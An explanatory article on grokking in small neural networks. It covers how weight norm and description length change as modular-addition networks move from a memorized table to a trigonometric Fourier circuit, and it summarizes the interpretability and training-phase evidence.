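# How network complexity changes during grokking, from memorized table to general algorithm

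## The grokking experiment and the question of complexity

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Early in training, the network answers every training example correctly but fails on examples it has not seen. After many times as many steps on the same training examples, its accuracy on the unseen ones climbs from low to near perfect.

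In the usual account, the network first memorizes its training examples as a table and fails on other examples. Further training builds a general circuit, a part of the network that computes the rule itself, and the circuit takes over from the table. A rule is shorter to write down than a long table, so one would expect the network to get simpler as it generalizes, and by several measures it does. In many runs the weights shrink, and a simplified copy of them compresses into a smaller file. Researchers disagree about how this simplification relates to the switch from table to circuit.

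### One run in detail

In the modular addition task, a network has to predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a prime number p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, so the full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. They trained on 30% of the cells, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the rest. Modular arithmetic suits grokking experiments partly because, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes, the table is finite, so an experimenter can check every held-out pair instead of estimating accuracy from a sample.

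The network is a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind current language models. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network turns each symbol into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads carry information from the two operands to the position of the answer, and a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result. The network then outputs 113 scores, one per possible answer. It has a little over 200,000 weights.

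Training lowers the loss. The network's scores are converted to probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training pairs. It is about 4.7 when the network gives all 113 answers equal probability and near zero when it gives the correct answer a probability near 1. At each step, the optimizer (here AdamW) uses the loss on all training pairs to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Each step is therefore one pass over the training set, called an epoch, and the run lasts 40,000 epochs.

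AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. This run uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, so the decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. A weight that gets no gradient from the loss therefore shrinks by about 63% in a thousand steps. The same decay strength can have different effects in different studies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for instance, adds the decay term to the gradient before the optimizer rescales it, and its experiments show that this choice matters.

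Nanda and colleagues ran the experiment from five random starting points, or seeds. In all five, the network had memorized its training pairs by around epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until it rose to nearly 100% after roughly 10,000 epochs, though the timing varied by seed. The circuit these networks learned adds the two numbers as angles on a circle.

The delay depends on the settings, and grokking occurs only when the amount of training data is intermediate. With 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, the same network generalizes at once. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With 30% of the pairs and p = 53, the network never generalized at decay strength 1 but did at strength 5. With the same 30% and p = 401, it learned the rule straight away.

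### Origin and spread

The term "grokking" comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and Google. They trained a two-layer transformer on part of a table for an operation on two symbols and tested whether it could fill in the rest, a task they compared to Sudoku. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97, with half the table in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half, barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The researchers used no weight decay in that run, to show how late generalization can begin. In most of their other experiments they set weight decay to 1, which more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30%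 of the data used for training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

By 2026 grokking is easy to reproduce, but only at suitable settings. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Their baseline, a small plain network (no attention, only layers of hidden units), fitted the training pairs by step 1,000 but did not pass 99% test accuracy until step 33,000. Five transformers and five plain four-layer networks, each type at settings that suited it, all grokked. Five narrower four-layer networks with four times the weight decay and a third of the learning rate all failed to grok. Studies also measure grokking differently. Manir and Rupa count the steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy, whereas *Grokking Can Be Steered* requires that test accuracy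 first exceed 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%.

Other work has found grokking beyond small arithmetic networks. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) measured delayed generalization under a single protocol in networks of 12 thousand, 1 million and 50 million weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, statistical models that are not neural networks. In the largest case, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They report "local grokking", in which benchmark scores improve well after the training loss on related text has levelled off, at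 different times for different groups of text. This is only an analogue of the arithmetic experiment, because a language model sees most of its text about once and the benchmarks are a different task from the training.

### Ways to measure complexity

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is exact and takes little compute, and weight decay acts on it directly. But it is an incomplete measure of complexity because it doesn't account for the precision of each weight. The weights 0.5 and 0.4837261 contribute almost equally to the norm, but the second takes far more digits to write down.

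Description length measures those digits as the number of bits needed to write something down. In a grokking experiment, that can be the network's weights or the training labels. Each label in the run above is one of 113 possible answers and takes about 6.8 bits, so a plain list of the roughly 3,830 labels takes about 26,000 bits. Since the answers follow a rule, a short program could print the same list.

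The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes K(s) by at most a constant that does not depend on s, so the choice of language matters little for long strings. A counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) implies that at least 99.9% of all strings of a given length have no program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. A table of random answers is almost certainly one of these strings, while the addition table is a rare exception.

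K cannot be computed in general, but compression gives an upper bound. A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is a program that prints the original, so K cannot exceed their combined length. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to network weights. K may be smaller than the bound, because a shorter program may exist that the compressor did not find. Ruling that out would require running every shorter program to see which ones print the string, but some never stop, and no general method identifies them. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains this difficulty, known as the halting problem. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that the shortest length found so far falls to K as candidate programs are given more and more running time, although nobody can tell in general when it has reached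 K.

The compressed size of data can be far larger than the shortest program that generates it. For example, a short program can generate any number of digits of π, yet an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in them. So when a network's compressed size falls during training, the network may have become simpler, or its weights may have taken on a form that the compressor handles better.

The minimum description length principle puts the labels and the network on one scale. Among candidate models M for data D, it prefers the one that minimizes

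H(D|M) + C(M),

where H(D|M) is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the model's help, and C(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model. For a network that outputs probabilities, H(D|M) is the training loss, summed over all examples and converted to bits. Applied to the training labels of the run above, with the list of pairs taken as given, the sum looks like this:

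| Model | H(D&#124;M) | C(M) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess over 113 answers | about 26,000 bits | almost nothing | about 26,000 bits |
| Lookup table of the answers | 0 | about 26,000 bits | about 26,000 bits |
| Program for (a + b) mod 113 | 0 | a few hundred bits at most | a few hundred bits |

DeMoss and colleagues point out that a lookup table compresses the data no better than guessing, because it only moves bits from the error term to the complexity term, C(M). Once a network fits its training set, the error term is close to zero for both the table and the circuit, so only C(M) distinguishes them.

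C(M) is hard to measure for a real network. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. At 32 bits each, the raw weights of the network above come to more than 6 million bits, over two hundred times the length of the list of answers, and that figure stays the same throughout training. Measuring a change in complexity therefore requires deciding what in the weights counts as detail and what counts as noise.

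### Tracks, causes, accompanies

Suppose that some measure of complexity falls while the general circuit takes over. The observation fits three readings, which part ways in other experiments.

A complexity measure tracks the shift from table to algorithm if, across seeds, primes and training fractions, it falls when the circuit replaces the table and stays high where the table persists. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed the weight norm in 20 configurations, 14 of which had a real delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict when the network would grok (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm dropped faster grokked sooner. The consistent drop is weaker evidence of tracking than it looks, because once the training loss is near zero, weight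 decay tends to pull the norm down whether or not a circuit forms. The informative runs are therefore those in which the norm falls but test accuracy never rises.

The measure *causes* the shift if changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes whether or when the circuit takes over. The weight norm can be changed directly with a norm clamp, which resets it to a chosen value after every training step. But the clamp also changes the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights, which is larger at a smaller norm. Compressed size can't be set directly. An experimenter can only add a penalty or noise that tends to lower it, and either may also change other things.

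The complexity measure merely accompanies the shift if both follow from something else and an experiment can separate them, so that complexity falls without a circuit appearing, or the circuit takes over without a fall in complexity. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve on paper in which something like this happens. Its inputs contain one faint feature that determines the answer and hundreds of random features unrelated to it. Training first fits nearly all the examples through the random features and learns the faint one slowly, which produces grokking even without weight decay. In the equations for that case, the weights on the random features shrink in proportion as the model learns the real feature, because less of the answer is left for them to supply. The shrinking therefore results from learning the rule.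 The weights that carry the rule grow at the same time, so the norm of the whole model need not fall.

Claims about what causes grokking also need to specify whether they mean the pressure toward simplicity or the measured fall in complexity. Weight decay is one such pressure, and it acts from the first training step, even while complexity is still rising. Experimenters measure the fall from saved copies of the network. The pressure could contribute to grokking even if the fall does not. For example, weight decay might shrink the weights that store the memorized table and so reveal a general circuit that had already formed, with lower complexity as a by-product.

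Most of the early evidence concerns regularization. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, their network did not grok and showed no sign of forming the circuit. Power and colleagues did see grokking without weight decay, but only close to the millionth step, and the standard run of Nanda and colleagues stops at 40,000. The tasks and networks also differ, so the two results are compatible. Weight decay strongly affects the timing of grokking but may not be necessary for it. Weight decay also does not guarantee a simple network. DeMoss and colleagues observe that small weights can still store information in their fine detail, and they found that this happens in practice. They mainly compare regularized networks, whose compressed size rises and then falls as they generalize, with unregularized ones, whose compressed size stays high and which never generalize. The two groups differ in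 both regularization and measured complexity, so the comparison cannot show which of the two explains why only the regularized networks generalize.

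## The memorized table and the trigonometric circuit

A complexity measure can detect the switch from table to circuit only if the two differ in how much the network has to store. The task determines much of that difference, so we can roughly estimate it before looking at any weights.

### What the table costs

A plain list of the training answers in the run above takes about 26,000 bits, and each additional training pair adds log₂(113), or about 6.8 bits. The list would take about 52,000 bits if the training set contained 60% of the pairs, and the full table takes about 87,000 bits.

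The table can be made slightly smaller because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter in addition. About 30% of the training pairs (a, b) also have their mirror image (b, a) in the training set. Storing the shared answer once for each mirrored pair would leave about 3,260 entries, or 22,000 bits.

A program for the rule needs the number p, an addition and a remainder, and its length does not depend on the number of training pairs. Raising p from 113 to 401 adds only two binary digits to the program, while 30% of the table grows from 26,000 bits to about 417,000. In an appendix they label as speculation, Nanda and colleagues suggest that the amount of data matters so much because the complexity of memorizing grows with the training set while that of the rule does not, so at some size the rule becomes simpler. This would fit their results with other primes. The network needed stronger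 weight decay at p = 53, where the table takes under 5,000 bits, and learned the rule at once at p = 401.

These figures are for the shortest plain list, and nothing pushes a network to store the table that compactly. This network has more than fifty weights per training label, so it has plenty of room to store the table inefficiently.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network computes by analyzing its weights. In their account, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p and k, the frequency, is a whole number. Moving p steps along the circle always returns to the starting point, so a sum and its remainder after division by p land on the same point, just as 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock on a clock face. For one frequency, the computation has three steps.

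1. The embedding, the learned list of 128 values for each symbol, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. The attention heads and hidden units multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

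That last cosine reaches 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and so only for the correct answer.

A small case can be done by hand. Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, so that one step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The summed angle then has cosine (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623 and sine (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782. Those are the coordinates of the number 1, which is the remainder of 8 after division by 7. The scores for the seven candidates are:

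| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(8−c)) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The correct answer has the highest score, but converting the scores to probabilities gives it only about 31%. Multiplying every score by 20 raises that to about 99.9%, and a network does this by using larger weights.

With p = 113, the margin between the correct answer and the closest wrong one is nearly zero. Nanda and colleagues give the example of k = 14, where an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn of 113. Changing the frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and so every k has a wrong answer that lands one step from the correct one and scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. To put the correct answer ten points ahead of that wrong answer, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500.

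The network instead adds up the scores from several frequencies. A wrong answer that almost ties with the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network in the main run used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so multiplying the scores by about 4.2 is enough for a ten-point lead.

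### Evidence from the trained network

Much of the evidence comes from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. A list with one entry for each number from 0 to 112 breaks down into a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Random weights would have their strength spread over all of these frequencies. In the trained embedding, only six had appreciable strength, and the later layers made significant use of only five.

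The same five frequencies account for most of the computation in the later layers. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity across all inputs. The matrix that turns hidden units into scores is very nearly a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Nanda and colleagues also checked the trigonometric identity, which requires the coefficients of cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) to be equal in size and opposite in sign. Along the direction for cos(14·2πc/113), the units' activity was 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), plus smaller terms. In each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of the summed angle explained between 93% and 98% of the activity.

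A good fit could still miss what the network relies on, so they also ran ablations, removing or replacing part of the computation and measuring the loss again. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| What they changed | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| Replaced the 433 units by their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
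| Removed those ten directions and kept the rest | 5.27 |
| Kept only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.7. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss sharply. The percentages in the table make the improvements look more impressive than they are, since the loss was already close to zero and accuracy near 100%. The important result is that deleting about 12,700 of the 12,769 wave components in the scores did not hurt performance.

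The other four seeds each settled on three or four frequencies, which differed from seed to seed (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31). Removing these frequencies raised the test loss to 6.5 or more in every case. The trigonometric account fit other set-ups less well. A network trained on 80% of the pairs used just two frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variation in its scores. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, did not have embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies. The account is strongest for a small transformer trained with weight decay on a limited share of the table, which is the case most relevant to grokking.

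### Writing the weights down by formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without training, rather than reverse engineering a formula from a trained network. His network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its input. The unit's input weights are two cosine waves of the same frequency, one over the first number and one over the second, each shifted by its own random phase. Its output weights are a wave of that frequency over the candidate answers.

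A unit multiplies its inputs by squaring their sum. When it receives cos A + cos B, the square contains the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A+B) + cos(A−B), the first of which depends on the sum A+B. Gromov sets the phase of each unit's output wave to the sum of its two input phases. The phases then cancel in the term that peaks at the correct answer, so all the units reinforce one another there. Every other term keeps a random phase that differs from unit to unit, so those terms tend to average out. They average out better in wider networks, so accuracy rises with width.

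This comes close to proving that a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can have a very short description. A few lines of code that draw the phases from a random number generator can print the weights of an accurate network of any width.

Reports differ on whether training finds these weights. In Gromov's experiments, the trained phases obeyed his constraint approximately, more tightly under AdamW than under plain gradient descent, and trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than his formula needs. He attributed the smaller width to training, which can adjust each phase individually instead of relying on random phases to cancel. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes the trained weights as qualitatively similar to his, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports the same for sums of four numbers. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues disagree in a footnote to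 *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), saying that in their experience gradient descent did not find his solution. Part of the disagreement may be over how closely the weights must match to count as the same solution, since Gromov's own measurements showed leftover noise in the trained weights.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of trained weights. They trained a network with 512 hidden units at p = 23, mostly on the complete table to avoid grokking. After training, a frequency, a phase and two strengths described each unit's 46 weights almost perfectly, so about 2,000 numbers describe the network's roughly 23,500 weights. The output phase was twice the input phase, as Gromov's constraint requires when both numbers being added share the same input weights. The strengths were nearly equal across units.

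They then swapped the trained network's activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its input. The network had learned with ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they used the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential instead, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with the plain input or its cube. The functions that worked all have a component that gives the same value for x and −x, and that component generates the products the circuit needs.

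Their analysis also found a flaw in the circuit. Even when the phases cancel perfectly, the scores have false peaks at twice the first number and twice the second, each half as high as the true peak. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 3. The correct answer still wins once the weights are large enough.

### Clocks, pizzas and other circuits

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm above the Clock in 2023 and described the Pizza, an alternative to using the identity in step 2. A Pizza network adds the two points as arrows instead of adding their angles. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the sum of the arrows is (−1.12, −0.54), which points at 205.7 degrees. This is half the summed angle, so later layers can double it to recover the answer. The length of the sum, 1.25 here, depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For some pairs it is close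 to zero and the signal almost disappears, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues attributed the two algorithms to two kinds of attention, one learned and one held uniform. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They trained hundreds of networks at p = 59 and examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both types, the values entering the hidden layer formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding arrows, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A plain network that receives the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead, and its output hardly depended on the distance between the numbers.

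*Grokking Can Be Steered* seems to point the other way. Its plain networks at p = 31 scored 0.976 to 0.990 on a test from Zhong and colleagues, where a Clock network scores 0.85 and a Pizza network 0.17. Both findings can hold, because the test uses the network's final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make their claim about the first hidden layer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in an artificial Pizza network, and that the reverse is true. A high percentage of variance explained is therefore weak evidence for one circuit over the other, and this applies to part of the 2023 evidence too.

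Nanda and colleagues modelled the hidden units as products of waves in a and b, and found that two of the four attention heads already compute such products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite a correction to this account of where the multiplication happens: McCracken and others (2025) found that the input to a first-layer unit is closer to a plain sum of one wave in a and one in b, as in Gromov's construction. McCracken and others also proposed describing all these circuits as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each frequency leaves a scattered set of plausible answers, and only the correct one is plausible at every frequency. On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p.

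Networks often use more frequencies than they need. He et al. found all 11 possible frequencies in their wide network at p = 23. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, recovering 95% of the test accuracy took an average of 6.7 of the 15 available frequencies for networks trained with Adam, and 9.3 for networks trained with another learning rule. The circuits that implement the arithmetic rule vary in size with the network and the training method, even though the rule has one shortest program.

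Similar circuits turn up on related tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes earlier work on modular multiplication, where analytic weights from 2024 contain the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents, and the same circle can be used. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products from step 2 inside an image generator that is given pictures of two classes and must draw the class that is their sum. The theoretical paper *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that shared waves can represent the entire addition table without an independent entry per cell. It adds that a network need not follow the formula literally.

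### How the table sits in the weights

Much less is known about the memorized table than about the circuit. Nanda and colleagues traced the circuit to particular weights, but nobody appears to have published a similar map for individual memorized sums. Researchers have only a mathematical description of early training and some partial observations.

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that early in training a network behaves like a kernel predictor, which answers a new question by comparing it with every training example and adding up the results, each multiplied by a coefficient fitted to that example. Each training example contributes a small pattern of changes across the network's weights, and these patterns overlap, so no single weight holds a table entry. The number of coefficients grows with the training set, as the size of a table would. They prove that such a predictor can fit the training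 pairs exactly, but cannot do well on unseen pairs unless it is trained on some fixed share of the whole table, however large p is. Networks with small weights can do well when trained on a share that shrinks as p grows. In their experiments, the comparison rule hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically.

He and colleagues studied a network as it memorized, training it on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. They found what they call a perturbed Fourier solution, in which each hidden unit carried a mixture of many frequencies instead of the single frequency it has in the finished circuit. The network first fitted the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the remaining training pairs dropped to zero. At the end of memorization it answered all the training pairs and their mirror images correctly and failed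 on everything else. Its correct answers on the mirror images are not a sign of generalization, because the network adds the codes for its two inputs at the very start and cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a).

So the table may not be entirely separate from the circuit. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim. It studied plain ReLU networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalized and got only 0.40% of answers right. The phases of their input and output waves still largely obeyed the sum rule from Gromov's construction, and idealized networks built from those phases reached 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. A more cautious reading is that only the correct phases were present, since the idealized networks also had clean waves that the trained ones lacked.

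This overlap makes a pure table hard to obtain from an ordinary run, so researchers often use random labels instead. They replace each correct answer with a random number below p, which leaves no rule to find. Gromov counts p^(p²) possible tables for a given p and notes that generalization is impossible on the overwhelming majority because their entries are arbitrary. A network that fits random labels must have stored all of them, which takes at least 6.8 bits per label at p = 113. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses such networks to measure how quickly networks of different sizes memorize. *To grok or not to grok* randomizes only a fraction of the labels, so that one network has to learn the rule and store exceptions to it. Random labels also let researchers compare the weight norms that a table and a circuit need.

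A network trained on random labels is an imperfect substitute for the memorizing network. Correct labels are the same for (a, b) and (b, a), which saves about 4,000 bits, but random labels usually differ, so a table of them lacks this saving. The network of He and colleagues could not even fit such conflicting labels. The 2026 results suggest that a table of correct answers may also contain the beginnings of the circuit, in which case a random-label network would overstate how much the memorizing network had to store.

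## The order in which the table, the circuit and the cleanup appear

A network can contain most of a working circuit and still get unseen sums wrong, because what remains of the table adds errors to its scores. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when the circuit forms. To find out when it formed, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the circuit did alone, and how well the rest of the network did without it, throughout their main training run.

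### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures apply the Fourier transform to the network's scores for each candidate answer, which gives a constant plus waves in a and b. In the finished network, 20 of these waves carry the circuit's answer, four for each of the five frequencies the network settled on. The scores at any point in training therefore split into three parts:

scores = constant + 20 key waves + all other waves.

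Restricted loss is the network's loss after the experimenter deletes every wave except the 20 key ones. It falls once the circuit can give correct answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the experimenter deletes only those 20 waves. A table should spread its strength over thousands of waves, so deleting 20 should hardly harm it, but a network that relies on the circuit stops giving correct answers. A low excluded loss therefore means that the table still accounts for the training pairs, and a rising one means that the network is coming to rely on the circuit.

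The second measure assumes that the table is spread out in this way, which fits the mixture of frequencies that He and colleagues later found in a memorizing network.

### Three phases in the main run

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
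| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without using the key waves. During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely change, but the network gradually shifts from using the table to using the circuit on the training pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly over these 8,000 epochs, then much more sharply during cleanup, when the test loss also drops.

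The network therefore builds most of the circuit before test accuracy jumps, and its weights shrink fastest while it discards what is left of the table. Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy during training with only the key waves kept in the scores. This accuracy was higher than the full network's, so the network could generalize before it removed the interference.

Circuit formation and cleanup overlap. The excluded loss rises during circuit formation, so the table is already weakening, and the restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving. Nanda and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the strengths of the frequencies in the weights. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong, and would be about 0.91 if five of the 56 shared all the strength equally. The coefficient rose sharply only during cleanup, so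 the weights still held many unneeded frequencies when the circuit was already working.

A steady decline in the table can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose that for some unseen pair the circuit puts the correct answer 10 points ahead of every other answer, while leftovers of the table add 13 points to one wrong answer. The network then gives the correct answer a probability of about 5%, and the loss on that pair is about 3.05. If the leftovers shrink to 7 points, the probability rises to about 95% and the loss falls to about 0.05. The circuit's score depends only on a + b − c, so its lead is roughly the same for every pair, and the leftovers can fall below that lead for many pairs at about the same time.

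### How general the order is

Nanda and colleagues found the same three phases in the four other seeds, though circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each run. In a two-layer transformer, excluded loss also changed smoothly before grokking, although sudden instabilities in training made the result harder to interpret. They concluded that the network without weight decay never formed the circuit because its excluded loss did not rise.

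Nanda and colleagues picked the key frequencies from the finished network and then looked for them earlier in training, so a steady rise might partly reflect how they were selected. In a footnote, they describe a version that avoids this by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. The resulting curves looked broadly similar.

*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a dialogue between Kaarel and Dmitry on the online forum LessWrong, gives more informal evidence from experiments on modular addition that Dmitry ran with Nina Rimsky. It plots the loss for every frequency in one network, which had room for up to 12 frequencies and learned five. Those five separated from the rest very early in training, and the others settled at a level where they made no difference. This suggests that the frequencies are determined long before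 the circuit is strong enough to affect test accuracy, though the dialogue gives only one plot and doesn't report the number of runs.

Dmitry also reports that in most of the architectures they tried, accuracy on unseen pairs began to improve rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50%, so those networks began to generalize before they had finished memorizing. The three phases therefore describe only networks that grok in the sense used here. With a different architecture or learning rate, the circuit can develop alongside memorization or get ahead of it.

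In the dialogue, Dmitry explains why the table usually comes first. A network can memorize each training pair almost independently, with a small adjustment that immediately reduces the loss. The parts of a circuit help only when they work together, so the gradient toward the circuit is weak at first and grows as the parts improve. Nanda and colleagues offer a similar account in an appendix of speculations. On both accounts, progress can start slowly and then accelerate without a special trigger.

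### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, gave an early account of the same changeover on a different task, sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three from 1,000 examples. The researchers trained a network with one layer of 1,000 hidden units, using weight decay and five random seeds.

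To find the part of the network that determined its answers, they deleted hidden units, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. They call the number of remaining units effective sparsity. It dropped by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped from chance to perfect. The final subnetwork had 6 units in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

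Those sizes match two circuits that the researchers could write down by hand. An eight-unit network can assign one unit to each combination of the three relevant values, and a modified version needs only six units. The network became far simpler, but no run found the four-unit solution that also exists.

Merrill and colleagues then followed the units of the final subnetwork back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their average weight norm was about the same as the other units'. It then grew rapidly while the other units' norm slowly decayed. The weight norm of the whole network combines both changes, so it can fall even while a circuit grows. The sum of squared weights in the modular addition run may likewise fall because a large table decays faster than a small circuit grows.

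In Merrill and colleagues' account, the circuit emerges much closer to the jump than it does in the modular addition run. Part of the difference may come from how they measured it. They tracked how often the small subnetwork, acting alone, gave the same answers on the test set as the full network. Before the jump, the full network was guessing, so a subnetwork that already computed parity correctly would have disagreed with it about half the time. Low agreement at that stage therefore cannot show that the subnetwork was unable to compute parity. The weight norms are firmer evidence, but they only show when the units stand out in size, and a circuit could be forming while its units are still of ordinary size.

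The researchers believe the growth in norm likely caused the subnetwork to take over, but they did not intervene to test this. They also found that the dense network did more than memorize a table. Like the network of He and colleagues, a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition appeared to answer its training pairs with the two numbers swapped before it grokked. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

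### Representation and readout

A more recent study, *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), splits the network by position instead of by frequency. It treats everything up to the last hidden layer as an encoder, which turns an input into a list of values called its representation. The final layer, the readout, converts that list into scores. The study's hypothesis is that the encoder improves slowly throughout training, while the readout quickly adjusts to the training examples using whatever the encoder supplies.

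The experiments covered modular addition with p = 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. Each task used a plain network and a transformer, with three seeds for each combination. The comparison runs used versions that did not grok, usually with more data or a smaller initial output layer.

They tracked the encoder by its critical dimension. For each correct answer, they grouped the representations of all inputs with that answer into a cloud, then projected the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries separate the clouds at least half the time. A low value means the encoder has sorted the inputs by answer so well that the answers can be separated using only a few dimensions.

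The critical dimension fell gradually, starting before the jump in test accuracy. Chou and colleagues date the start of grokking to when test accuracy first exceeds 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity. By then, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall had happened on training inputs and 5% to 50% on test inputs, depending on the task and network.

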